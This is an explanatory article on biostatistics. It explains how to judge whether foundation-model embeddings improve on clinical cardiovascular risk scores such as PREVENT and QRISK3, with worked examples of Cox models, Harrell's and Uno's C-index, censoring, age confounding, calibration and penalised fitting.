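# Do learned representations improve on clinical risk scores? How to measure the added predictive value

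## Risk scores, survival data and learned representations

A clinical risk score is a published equation that estimates a person's risk of disease over a fixed period from a few routine measurements, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors use these scores mainly to decide who should receive preventive treatment. Cardiovascular medicine has relied on them for more than three decades, according to the American Heart Association (AHA) scientific statement *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026). The main scores in the United States have been the Framingham models, followed by the pooled cohort equations and then PREVENT, the current standard.

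More recently, researchers have begun training machine-learning models that compress a sleep recording, a scan, a set of blood tests or a whole health record into a list of numbers called an embedding, or learned representation. A second, much simpler model then predicts disease or death from the embedding. Papers on these models often report that the embedding predicts better than age, sex and body mass index (BMI), or better than an established score. The value of such a result depends on how the researchers made the comparison, which relies on the statistics of survival data.

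### Time-to-event data and the Cox model

Studies of disease risk follow people for years and record who has a heart attack or stroke, and when. The data for each person are the length of follow-up and whether it ended in an event, which it often does not. Suppose a ten-year study follows four people. Ana has a heart attack in year 3, Ben moves abroad in good health in year 5, Chloe has a heart attack in year 8, and Dev reaches year 10 without one. Ben and Dev are censored, meaning that their follow-up ended before any event. Counting Ben as healthy at ten years would assume five years of good health that nobody observed. Leaving out everyone who moved away would discard the years they were observed and push the estimated risk too high, because none of the people left out had a recorded event.

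The usual remedy is the Cox model, a regression in which predictors multiply the rate of the event:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ)

Here h(t | x) is the event rate at time t among people with measurements x who have not yet had the event, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate common to everyone. The sum in the exponent is the linear predictor, η. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the rate by exp(β₁), and the model assumes this factor stays the same throughout follow-up.

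To estimate the coefficients, the fitting procedure compares each person who has an event with everyone still under observation at that moment. In the small study above, it looks for the coefficients that maximise

[exp(η_Ana) / (exp(η_Ana) + exp(η_Ben) + exp(η_Chloe) + exp(η_Dev))] × [exp(η_Chloe) / (exp(η_Chloe) + exp(η_Dev))]

Ben is included in the first fraction but not the second, so the calculation uses exactly the five years for which he was observed. The baseline rate cancels out. This works only if people who leave a study have the same later risk as similar people who stay. That assumption is harder to defend when people die of another cause, since someone who has died of cancer can no longer have a heart attack. Statisticians call such a death a competing risk, and some scores adjust for it.

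Turning a linear predictor into a percentage takes one more ingredient, the share of average people who remain event-free for ten years. Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2014), in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk*, the document that introduced the pooled cohort equations, work through an example. A white man of 55 has a total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 mg/dL and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120 mm Hg. He does not smoke and has no diabetes. His linear predictor is 60.69, the average for white men is 61.18, and baseline ten-year survival is 0.9144:

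risk = 1 − 0.9144^exp(60.69 − 61.18) = 5.3%

If the same man smoked, the published coefficients would raise his linear predictor by about 0.64. That would multiply his event rate by 1.9 and bring his ten-year risk to roughly 10%.

The linear predictor alone determines how a model ranks people, while the baseline survival sets the level of the predicted risks. Two models can therefore rank people identically but predict different risks for them. The C-index, which medical papers usually call the C-statistic, measures only the ranking, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect order.

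### Framingham, the pooled cohort equations and PREVENT

The Framingham Heart Study, a long-running cohort in Massachusetts, has produced several risk scores. Versions from 1998 and 2001 predict only coronary heart disease. In recent papers, "the Framingham score" tends to refer to the general cardiovascular score from *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008), which uses separate Cox models for men and women to predict any first cardiovascular event. The paper also includes a simpler version that needs no laboratory tests.

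Five years later, a work group of the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the AHA decided not to keep the older Framingham coronary score in its guideline because, as Goff and colleagues explain, the score came from an exclusively white population and left out stroke. The group pooled data from five US cohorts and fitted separate equations by sex and by race. It restricted the outcome to "hard" atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), meaning heart attack, death from coronary heart disease, and stroke. It excluded heart failure because the cohorts had recorded it inconsistently, and procedures to reopen arteries because their frequency depends on local medical habit. The group also tried adding diastolic blood pressure, family history, chronic kidney disease and BMI, but left them out because none significantly improved discrimination, the ability to separate people who go on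 to have events from those who do not.

By the 2020s the pooled cohort equations could overestimate risk, because smoking, cholesterol levels and treatment had changed since the cohorts enrolled their members. Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023) present a replacement, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of CVD Events), in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*. PREVENT drops race as a predictor, adds kidney function, and includes heart failure in the outcome. It also adjusts for the competing risk of death from other causes. Its developers measured follow-up by age instead of years since enrolment, so they could chain together estimates for successive ages and predict risk over 30 years without following the same people for 30 years.

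| | Framingham (2008) | Pooled cohort equations (2013) | PREVENT (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood-pressure treatment, smoking, diabetes | The same, plus race | Framingham's inputs, plus kidney filtration rate (eGFR) and statin use |
| Outcome | Coronary heart disease, stroke, peripheral artery disease or heart failure | Heart attack, coronary death or stroke | ASCVD and heart failure, together or separately |
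| Ages | 30–74 | 40–79 | 30–79; 30–59 for 30-year risk |
| Horizon | 10 years | 10 years | 10 and 30 years |
| Derivation sample | 8,491 people, 1,174 with events | 24,626 people, 2,689 events | About 3.3 million people in 25 data sets |
| C-index at publication | 0.763 in men, 0.793 in women | 0.713 (African-American men) to 0.818 (African-American women) | 0.757 in men, 0.794 in women (total cardiovascular disease) |

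PREVENT is a family of equations, and the table lists the inputs for its base version for total cardiovascular disease. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, the ASCVD version takes the same inputs, while the heart failure version adds BMI and omits cholesterol. Doctors can also enter three optional values: urine albumin, haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and an index of neighbourhood deprivation.

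The figures in the bottom row of the table can't be used to rank the scores, because each is for a different outcome and a different population. PREVENT's figures are medians across 21 data sets, covering 3.3 million people, that were not used to derive the equations. The medians ranged from 0.736 to 0.799 for ASCVD alone and from 0.809 to 0.841 for heart failure.

In direct comparisons, PREVENT's C-index exceeded that of the pooled cohort equations by only 0.005 in women and 0.010 in men. Entering all three optional values, which cover kidney disease, blood sugar and deprivation, added a further 0.004 and 0.005, even though these are well-established influences on heart disease. Any claim that an embedding improves on these scores by several hundredths should be judged against these small gains.

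Britain's score is QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (2008) describes how researchers built and tested QRISK2 on the general-practice records of 2.3 million patients. The European Society of Cardiology endorses SCORE2, which estimates ten-year risk from age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure and non-HDL cholesterol, and is calibrated for four levels of local cardiovascular mortality (summarised in Pintea, Minciună and Pop, *Biomarkers for Screening and Diagnosis of Heart Failure in Cardiovascular–Kidney–Metabolic Syndrome*, 2026).

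### Treatment thresholds in current US guidelines

A score affects care through thresholds, and US guidelines now attach thresholds to two different PREVENT equations.

Decisions about blood pressure medication use PREVENT-CVD, the ten-year risk of ASCVD and heart failure combined. In its 2025 guideline, the American Heart Association advises adults with stage 1 hypertension (130–139 mm Hg systolic or 80–89 diastolic) and no known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease to start medication if their risk is 7.5% or more. Those below 7.5% first try three to six months of lifestyle change, and start medication if their pressure has not fallen below 130/80.

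For cholesterol the ACC and AHA switched in March 2026 from the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT-ASCVD, which leaves heart failure out. The new bands, for adults aged 30 to 79 with LDL ("bad") cholesterol between 70 and 189 mg/dL, appear in a summary by Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*:

| Ten-year PREVENT-ASCVD risk | Category | Statin advice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Reasonable if LDL cholesterol is 160 mg/dL or more, or if 30-year risk is 10% or more (ages 30–59) |
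| 3% to under 5% | Borderline | Reasonable after discussion between doctor and patient |
| 5% to under 10% | Intermediate | Recommended, at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | High | Recommended, high intensity |

The old bands, tied to the pooled cohort equations, began at 5%, 7.5% and 20%. PREVENT-ASCVD gives risks about 40–50% lower than those equations, according to a pocket version of the guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). The cut-offs were lowered largely for this reason, and a 3% cut-off on the new scale selects about as many adults as 5% did on the old one.

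The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) nonetheless reports an estimate, based on national survey data, that nearly 25 million more adults are now eligible for statins. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with low ten-year but elevated 30-year risk, which suggests that the new long-term criterion contributed more than the change of equation. "7.5% risk" means something different under each of the pooled cohort equations, PREVENT-ASCVD and PREVENT-CVD, which matters when comparing models.

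### What an embedding is

Researchers chose each input to these scores because epidemiologists had linked it to heart disease, doctors measure it routinely, and it helped predict risk in a regression. The PREVENT group considered machine learning but concluded, as Khan and colleagues report in the 2023 statement, that regression does as well when the inputs are a few established risk factors whose effects are well understood. The group allowed that machine learning might do better on problems with many risk factors and unknown interactions, which are the problems people build embeddings for.

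An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a person's raw data and that other models can use as input. The trained model is a function f that maps raw data r to a vector z = f(r), often with hundreds of entries. Researchers call f a foundation model when they have trained it on broad data without a single target outcome and reuse its embeddings for many tasks.

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on data from more than 15,000 volunteers in the Human Phenotype Project. The data covered 667 kinds of measurement, including blood tests, body scans, sleep, continuous glucose readings and gut bacteria. The researchers wrote each person's measurements as a time-ordered sequence and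 trained the network to predict the next item. They then froze the network, ran it on baseline data from the UK Biobank, a large British cohort, and used the resulting embeddings in a Cox model to predict 30 outcomes, including heart failure, chronic kidney disease and cardiovascular death. They did not use the Biobank's disease and death records to train the network.

The Cox model is the same as before, except that z replaces the familiar risk factors. An entry of an embedding has no agreed meaning, unlike an input to PREVENT such as systolic pressure. The same embedding can be used for any outcome by fitting new coefficients, while a score's inputs suit one family of outcomes. An embedding can also carry information that nobody meant to include. Age affects sleep, scans and blood, so a network that compresses such data well will probably encode something close to age even if it is never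 given a date of birth. Because age is among the strongest predictors of most chronic disease, an embedding may predict well partly because it encodes age.

### Three questions about an embedding's predictions

A paper that reports that an embedding "predicts disease" may be answering any of three questions. Here s is the linear predictor of the clinical score and z is the embedding.

To test whether the embedding predicts the outcome at all, researchers fit a model on z alone and check that it ranks people by risk better than chance. This is a weak test, because a network that extracted only the patient's age from a chest scan would pass it for almost any disease of later life.

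The right question for a clinic that wants to replace its risk score is whether the embedding predicts better than the score. Answering it means comparing a model on z with a model on s. Lutsker and colleagues made comparisons of this kind and found that the HealthFormer embeddings had a higher C-index than age, sex and BMI for 27 of the 30 outcomes, and a higher C-index than a clinical score wherever they had one to compare.

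Most clinics, though, already measure blood pressure and cholesterol and will continue to do so. They need to know whether the embedding z adds to the score s, which means comparing a model that uses both with one that uses s alone. Khan and colleagues insist on this comparison in their 2026 criteria, because a marker with excellent discrimination of its own may still have no clinical use if it doesn't improve on the pooled cohort equations or PREVENT. Even a cause of disease can fail this test. They attribute 17% of cardiovascular disease in the population to raised non-HDL cholesterol, yet adding non-HDL cholesterol to a base model changes the C-index by less than 0.01.

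An embedding can predict less well than a clinical score and still improve predictions when combined with it. Suppose the score has a C-index of 0.75 and a sleep embedding only 0.68. If disturbed sleep carries risk that blood pressure and cholesterol miss, the two together might reach 0.77. A different embedding might match the score at 0.75 and add nothing, because it has merely reconstructed the same risk factors. If an embedding does rank people better than the score, the best combination of the two must also beat the score, since that combination could give the score a weight of zero. The gain may come from new physiological information in the embedding, or only from giving age a weight that fits the study's participants better than the published coefficient does.

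## What the concordance index measures

Most comparisons between an embedding and a risk score report the difference between two C-indices. The C-index, or concordance index, is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed it in 1982 as an extension of the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a measure for yes-or-no outcomes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Survival data complicate this comparison, because people have their events at different times and censoring leaves some of those times unknown.

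### Counting pairs

Suppose a model predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack for five patients, and Grace moves away in year 6 without having had one:

| Patient | Follow-up | Outcome | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2 years | Heart attack | 24% |
| Finn | 4 years | Heart attack | 9% |
| Grace | 6 years | Censored | 12% |
| Hugo | 7 years | Heart attack | 15% |
| Iris | 9 years | Heart attack | 9% |

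Five people make ten pairs. A pair is comparable if the person with the shorter follow-up had the event, because only then is it certain whose event came first. It is concordant if that person also had the higher predicted risk, discordant if they had the lower one, and tied if the two predictions are equal. Harrell's C is

C = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / comparable pairs

or, in symbols,

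C = Σ δᵢ 1(Tᵢ < Tⱼ) [1(Mᵢ > Mⱼ) + ½ 1(Mᵢ = Mⱼ)] / Σ δᵢ 1(Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of people. T is the length of follow-up, M is the predicted risk, δ is 1 for someone who had the event and 0 for someone censored, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Event | Partners | Concordant | Tied | Discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, year 2 | Finn, Grace, Hugo, Iris | 4 | 0 | 0 |
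| Finn, year 4 | Grace, Hugo, Iris | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hugo, year 7 | Iris | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eight pairs are comparable, so C = (5 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.69. Grace's pairs with Hugo and Iris are excluded because she left before either of them had a heart attack, and nobody knows whether she had one first. Her pairs with Eva and Finn still count because they had their heart attacks while she was under observation.

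Finn and Iris have the same predicted risk, so their pair earns half a point, the average result of a random guess. Giving the tie no credit would lower C to 5/8 = 0.63, and dropping the pair would raise it to 5/7 = 0.71. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) compared the available tools in R and Python and found that they handle ties differently. This can bias a comparison, because a simple score that sorts people into a few categories produces many ties, while a model built on hundreds of continuous embedding values produces almost none. A package that gives ties no credit therefore penalises mainly the simple score.

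### Why the value depends on censoring

The same patients and predictions give a different C when the length of follow-up changes. If the study had stopped after three years, Eva's heart attack would have been the only event and C would have been 4/4 = 1. If it had stopped after five years, C would have been 4.5/7 = 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the full follow-up.

In *The concordance statistic and the Cox model*, Therneau and Watson (2017) rewrite C as a sum over events. Each event counts in proportion to the number of people still under observation when it happens, which is why Eva's heart attack contributes four pairs and Hugo's only one. That number would fall over time even without censoring, since people who have had the event leave the comparison. Censoring removes others as well, and when it is heavy, most of the weight falls on early events.

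Therneau and Watson simulated a risk score that separated people only after the first year, in a sample where three-quarters were heavily censored early on. With complete follow-up, the C-index would have been 0.77, but Harrell's C averaged 0.67. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* (White and Rapsomaniki, 2015) reports simulations in which Harrell's C was slightly too high instead. The direction of the error depends partly on whether a score ranks early events better or worse than late ones.

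The usual correction comes from Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*. Uno's C gives more weight to pairs of a kind that censoring tends to remove. If G(t) is the probability of remaining uncensored up to time t, each pair whose first event comes at time Tᵢ gets the weight

W = 1 / G(Tᵢ)²

The square is there because both members of the pair had to stay under observation until that moment. In the example nobody was censored before year 6, so the seven pairs that begin with Eva's or Finn's heart attack keep a weight of 1. In year 6 one of the three remaining patients left, and G fell to 2/3. The pair of Hugo and Iris therefore gets a weight of 1/(2/3)² = 2.25, to stand in for the late pairs that Grace's departure removed:

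Uno's C = (4 + 0.5 + 2.25) / (4 + 3 + 2.25) = 0.73

When few people remain under observation, G is close to zero and a handful of late pairs can dominate the result. Uno's method therefore sets a time limit, τ, and ignores pairs whose first event comes later. The choice of limit can change the result substantially. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, calculated both versions for a model of kidney cancer recurrence. With follow-up cut at five years, Harrell's C was 0.831 and Uno's was 0.812. Over the full 17 years, they were 0.822 and 0.672. The 17-year gap of 0.15 came entirely from the method of calculation and is at least fifteen times PREVENT's improvement on the pooled cohort equations.

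The weights also depend on how censoring is modeled. The simplest model assumes that leaving the study is unrelated to a person's characteristics. If older patients drop out more often, researchers can estimate G separately for people of different ages. According to *Estimating a time-dependent concordance index for survival prediction models* (2013), this requires that the censoring model is correct and that some people are still under observation at τ. If people leave because their health is failing in ways the data do not record, no common version of the C-index is unbiased.

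The error in Harrell's C generally doesn't cancel out when two models are compared on the same patients. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) points out that this error depends on how a model orders people relative to their censoring times. Two models that order people differently have different errors, and the difference ends up in ΔC. An embedding that mostly detects current illness and a score built on long-term risk factors are likely to differ in this way. Reporting Uno's C alongside Harrell's is an easy check, and some work on learned representations already does so. *Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction* (2026) reports both because heavy censoring can inflate Harrell's C.

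### Time-dependent AUC and risk at a fixed horizon

The time-dependent AUC avoids part of the problem by fixing a horizon of t years. It is the probability that a person who has the event by year t had a higher predicted risk than a person who is still event-free at that point:

AUC(t) = P(M₁ > M₂ | T₁ ≤ t, T₂ > t), with half credit for ties

Here T₁ and T₂ are the true event times. At five years, Eva and Finn are the cases and Grace, Hugo and Iris are the controls. Eva ranks above all three controls, while Finn ranks below two and ties with the third, so the five-year AUC is 3.5/6 = 0.58. The C-index for the same five years was 0.64. The two differ only because the C-index also includes the pair of Eva and Finn, since Eva's heart attack came first. The AUC leaves this pair out because both had a heart attack within five years.

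Nothing that happens after year t affects this measure. The status at year t of people censored earlier is unknown, so researchers account for them by weighting, much as Uno's C does.

The two measures can differ substantially on real data. For a model of breast cancer recurrence, Blanche and colleagues estimated a five-year AUC of 0.754 and a five-year Uno's C of 0.682. In a study of liver disease, they found blood clotting time barely separated patients by their status at eight years, with an AUC close to 0.5, although its C-index was above chance at every horizon.

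Their main result is a mathematical proof that the time-dependent AUC is proper for t-year risk and the C-index is not. They call a measure proper if no prediction made from the same information can score higher than the true t-year risk.

Their counterexample uses a single marker, Z, that affects when people have the event but not whether they have it within a year. The probability of an event by time s is

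F(s | Z) = 1 − exp(−s^exp(Z))

At s = 1 the exponent makes no difference, and everyone's risk is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. Before then the curves differ. Among people who have an event within the year, those with low Z tend to have it very early and those with high Z tend to have it close to one year. A forecaster who knew the true one-year risks would give everyone 63%, so every pair would be tied and the C-index would be 0.5. A Cox model based on Z has a C-index of 0.619 because it sorts early events from late ones, although this doesn't help predict who will have an event within the year. The one-year AUC is 0.5 for both.

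Blanche and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot arise if the order of people by event rate stays the same throughout follow-up, as it does whenever the Cox model is true. Fitting a Cox model does not ensure this, because the condition concerns the true event rates. They consider effects that change over time realistic in medicine, especially over long follow-up. An embedding could plausibly have such effects. For example, if a night's sleep recording reveals an undiagnosed illness, it may predict events well over the next two years but hardly at all in year nine.

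Treatment guidelines use ten-year risk, so a ten-year AUC matches the clinical question more closely than the C-index does. Blanche and colleagues criticize the C-index only for evaluating predictions of risk over a fixed period like this, and accept that it may still be valuable when the aim is to predict the order of events.

### Concordance from sex and age alone

A C-index of 0.75 sounds respectable, but for some diseases a model can reach it by knowing only each patient's sex. Take a cohort that is half men and a disease that only men get, such as prostate cancer. Let the model give all men one risk and all women a lower one. In every comparable pair, the person who had the event is a man. Half the time his partner is a woman, and the model is always right. The other half of the time his partner is another man, the predictions are tied, and the pair earns half a point:

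C = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

In a cohort that was 30% male, the same model would score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The effect is smaller for diseases that both sexes get. If men have twice the rate of a fairly rare disease and make up half the cohort, sex alone gives a concordance index of about 0.58.

SleepFM, a foundation model for sleep recordings, reached a C-index of 0.89 for prostate cancer, according to Bai (2026) of Stanford Medicine. If half the people compared with the men who developed prostate cancer were women, and the model always ranked women below men, an overall C-index of 0.89 would correspond to 0.78 among men. Some of that 0.78 would reflect age.

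The larger the age gap between two people, the better age predicts which of them will have an event first. White and Rapsomaniki fitted a Cox model to 349,137 people from 82 studies of cardiovascular disease, and in their model each additional year of age multiplies the event rate by 1.08. Suppose two people of different ages have the same sex, smoking habits, blood pressure and cholesterol. Under this model, if one of them has an event first, it will be the older one about 60% of the time when they are five years apart, 82% when they are 20 years apart, and 96% when they are 40 years apart. A cohort with a wide age range contains many pairs who are decades apart, and a model that includes even approximate age will rank nearly all of those pairs correctly. Approximate age gives almost no help in ranking a cohort of people who are all about 60.

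British general-practice records show how large the effect is. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested QRISK3 on 494,865 women and 473,392 men aged 25 to 84, and also calculated its C-index within age bands:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
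| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |

The overall concordance index is higher than the index within any single age band because it also includes pairs from different bands, such as a woman of 80 and a woman of 30, which are easy to rank.

The remedy is to calculate C within strata of age and sex, pairing only people of the same sex and similar age. For prostate cancer, the C-index of the model that knows only sex then drops from 0.75 to 0.5, as it should. Age bands of 10 or 20 years leave some of the effect of age, since a man of 64 is at higher risk than a man of 45. Narrower bands leave fewer pairs, which makes the estimate noisier. White and Rapsomaniki developed methods that adjust for age as a continuous variable and applied them to the 82 studies. Adjustment lowered the C-index in 77 of them, by as much as 0.21. Studies with a wider spread of ages tended to have much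 higher C-indices before adjustment, but this association disappeared afterwards.

The unadjusted C-index still accurately describes how well a model ranks the whole cohort, and age is a legitimate predictor. But every clinic already knows its patients' age and sex, so a C-index computed within age and sex strata comes closer to measuring what a sleep recording or a scan adds.

### Calibration, absolute risk and treatment decisions

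The C-index depends only on ranking, so halving every predicted risk in the five-patient example would leave it at 0.69. But Eva, Grace and Hugo are above the 10% threshold for high-intensity statins under the original predictions, and only Eva would be above it after halving.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates, and a model can have a nearly perfect C-index without it. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) reproduced a published model of hard-drive failure with a reported C-index of 0.958 and found that observed failure rates exceeded the average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 points at 36 months.

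QRISK3 does not account for deaths from other causes, and it overestimates cardiovascular risk in older people and those with several illnesses. Livingstone and colleagues built two models that do account for such deaths. CRISK uses the same predictors as QRISK3, and CRISK-CCI adds a count of other illnesses. In women, the three models had practically the same C-index, between 0.863 and 0.864. In men, CRISK-CCI had the lowest, at 0.819 against 0.832 for QRISK3. But CRISK-CCI was the best calibrated, and it would change many treatment decisions. It moved between 21% and 69% of women to a lower risk category, depending on the category QRISK3 had put them in. Someone choosing between these models on the C-index alone would have seen almost no difference in women and picked a worse-calibrated model for men.

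The C-index also ignores how large a difference in risk is and where it falls on the risk scale. A pair with predictions of 24% and 23.9% counts as much as a pair with 24% and 1%. A pair with 0.5% and 1% counts too, although neither person would be offered treatment under a 10% threshold. Partly for these reasons, some statisticians prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. *The index of prediction accuracy* (Kattan and Gerds, 2018) rescales the Brier score against a benchmark model, so that a single number reflects both ranking and calibration.

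### The dispute over relying on it

Statisticians have known about most of these weaknesses for years, but the use of machine learning for survival data has intensified the criticism. *Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models*, a position paper by Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), makes the most direct attack. It reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit the paper's stated aim, or did not justify the assumptions about censoring that those measures need. One of its examples is MOTOR, a foundation model trained on 55 million patient records. Its developers wanted to predict the time until a diagnosis, but tested the model with two versions of the C-index, the Brier score and a calibration test, none of which measures the error in predicted times.

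Lillelund and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every true event time. They used the same type of Cox model throughout and changed only the censoring. As the link between censoring and the event grew stronger, the model's true C-index fell from 0.634 to 0.609, because the censoring also worsened the model's fit. The usual estimates moved further from the true values and could even make the model appear to be improving.

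A different objection, from Sierra and colleagues, is that "the C-index" refers to several measures. They fitted five models to data on 1,937 breast cancer patients and scored them with several software packages, and the order of the models changed with the package. The clearest case was DeepHit, a neural network that came first under Antolini's C but last under Harrell's and Uno's versions. Antolini's C compares two people's predicted survival at the moment the first of them has the event. DeepHit probably did well on it because its training rewards that kind of ranking. Cox models were less sensitive to the choice because they rank people in the same order at every point in time. A C-index is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version, the software and the time limit. Researchers can also report whichever version favours their own model, a practice known as C-hacking.

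Defenders of the C-index reply that models should be compared on ranking because it does not depend on the level of risk in a particular population. They argue that a model can therefore be compared across studies with different event rates, and that miscalibration alone does not lower its C-index. They add that models with a higher C-index usually do better on other measures too. Lillelund and colleagues describe this defence but respond that good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities, especially in neural networks trained only to rank.

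Some evidence supports the defenders' last point. Da Silva and Alvares tested the critique on three published models from outside medicine and found problems that the C-index had not revealed, including the hard-drive model's miscalibration. But they found no significant effect when they tested whether relying on the C-index reverses the ranking of models, though three models are too few to settle the matter.

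The strongest argument for the C-index concerns miscalibration. Event rates change over time and differ between countries, so an older score may overestimate everyone's risk and still rank people well. Researchers can correct the overestimate by re-estimating the baseline risk, but this cannot repair a poor ranking. A Brier score would penalise the older score for its outdated baseline, and an embedding model fitted on the study's own data would look better partly for that reason. The C-index removes this advantage, but only if the miscalibration preserves the order of the whole cohort. A score that overestimates risk in women but not in men will rank many women too high, which lowers its C-index.

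Comparability across studies is a much weaker argument for the C-index, because the index depends on the spread of ages, the proportion of men and the pattern of censoring, even though it may not depend on the level of risk. In White and Rapsomaniki's data, age alone accounted for differences of up to 0.21. A comparison between an embedding and a score is meaningful when both models rank the same people over the same follow-up, using the same version of the C-index and treatment of ties.

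## From an embedding to a risk prediction

PREVENT comes with published coefficients that turn a patient's measurements into a risk. An embedding has no such coefficients, so they must be estimated from people whose outcomes are known. In most papers, researchers extract the network's internal values, pool them into one vector per person, reduce the number of dimensions, fit a penalised Cox model, and use the model to predict risk in people whose data were not used for fitting.

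### From hidden states to a ranking

HealthFormer illustrates each step. The UK Biobank had recorded only 74 of the model's 667 kinds of measurement, so the average participant's sequence had about 72 entries, or tokens. Lutsker and colleagues ran each sequence through the model's 14 layers and kept the last layer's output, which is a list of 768 numbers, called a hidden state, for each token.

A Cox model needs one vector of fixed length per person, so the researchers averaged the hidden states over the L tokens in the sequence:

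z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

This method, called mean pooling, is crude because it gives every measurement equal weight, but some form of pooling is necessary. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports that one token of a sleep recording carries far less information about a person's age, sex or BMI than the whole night does.

Lutsker and colleagues next applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which people's embeddings differ most and describes each person by their position along them. They kept the first 512 components. PCA doesn't use the outcome, so it can discard a direction that varies little between people but predicts disease well. It also reduced the 768 numbers by only a third, so preventing overfitting still depends mostly on the Cox model's penalty.

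For the evaluation, they split the cohort into five parts, or folds. They computed the PCA and fitted the Cox model on four folds, then applied both to the fifth and calculated Harrell's C. They repeated this until each fold had been held out once, and averaged the five values. Every prediction was therefore out-of-fold, meaning it came from a model that had not been trained on that person.

### What the penalty does

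Let xᵢ be the reduced vector for person i, with p entries, and ηᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₚxᵢₚ the linear predictor. An ordinary Cox fit maximises the logarithm of the product of fractions shown earlier for Ana and Chloe:

ℓ(β) = Σ δᵢ [ηᵢ − log Σ exp(ηⱼ)]

The outer sum runs over everyone, with δᵢ = 1 for people who had the event. The inner sum runs over those still under observation at that moment. A penalised fit maximises this instead:

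ℓ(β) − (λ/2)(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₚ²)

The second term is an L2, or ridge, penalty. It makes large coefficients costly, and λ sets the cost.

The four-person study shows why this is necessary. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 2 for Ana, who had the first heart attack, 1 for Chloe, who had the second, and 0 for Ben and Dev, who had none. The entry orders the events perfectly, so a larger coefficient always fits better and the unpenalised model has no best value:

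| Penalty λ | Fitted coefficient | Event rate multiplied by, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

A single predictor can put people in perfect order by chance only in a tiny sample, but a weighted sum of hundreds of predictors can easily come close in a much larger one. Suppose each person's 512 numbers were random noise, and 100 people in a large cohort had the event. Some weighted sum of those numbers would place all 100 in roughly the top 2% of the cohort. Its C-index would be about 0.98 in the people used to find the weights and 0.5 in anyone else.

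The penalty counters this by shrinking coefficients much more when few events support them than when many do. With many predictors, this changes their relative weights and therefore the ranking of patients by predicted risk. Too large a penalty also shrinks real effects. Software packages scale the two terms differently, so the same λ can be a strong penalty in one package and a weak one in another.

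Some researchers prefer the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. *MultiSigBERT* (2026) uses the lasso to predict survival in cancer patients from clinical text and other data. Ridge is a natural choice for embeddings because they tend to spread one piece of information over many correlated entries. Both models are linear in each entry. *A latent ODE approach to full-cycle biventricular cardiac motion modeling* (2026) allows nonlinear effects for an embedding of heart scans by replacing each entry with a flexible curve before the penalised fit.

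### Choosing the penalty

Lutsker and colleagues tried λ = 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 and used the best value in each fold, but they do not state which data they used to compare the values. The choice of data affects how far the resulting C-indices can be trusted.

Choosing the penalty by the likelihood in the training data would always favour λ = 0, since any penalty moves the coefficients away from the values that fit those data best. Choosing it on a further split within the training folds would be sound. But if it was chosen on the held-out fold, each reported C-index is the highest of four, and the selection favours whichever penalty did well in that fold by chance. If the four penalties were equally good and their C-indices varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest would be too high by about 0.005 on average. The real bias would be smaller, because four models fitted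 to the same people make similar errors, but it would still favour the embedding over a published score, which has no settings to tune.

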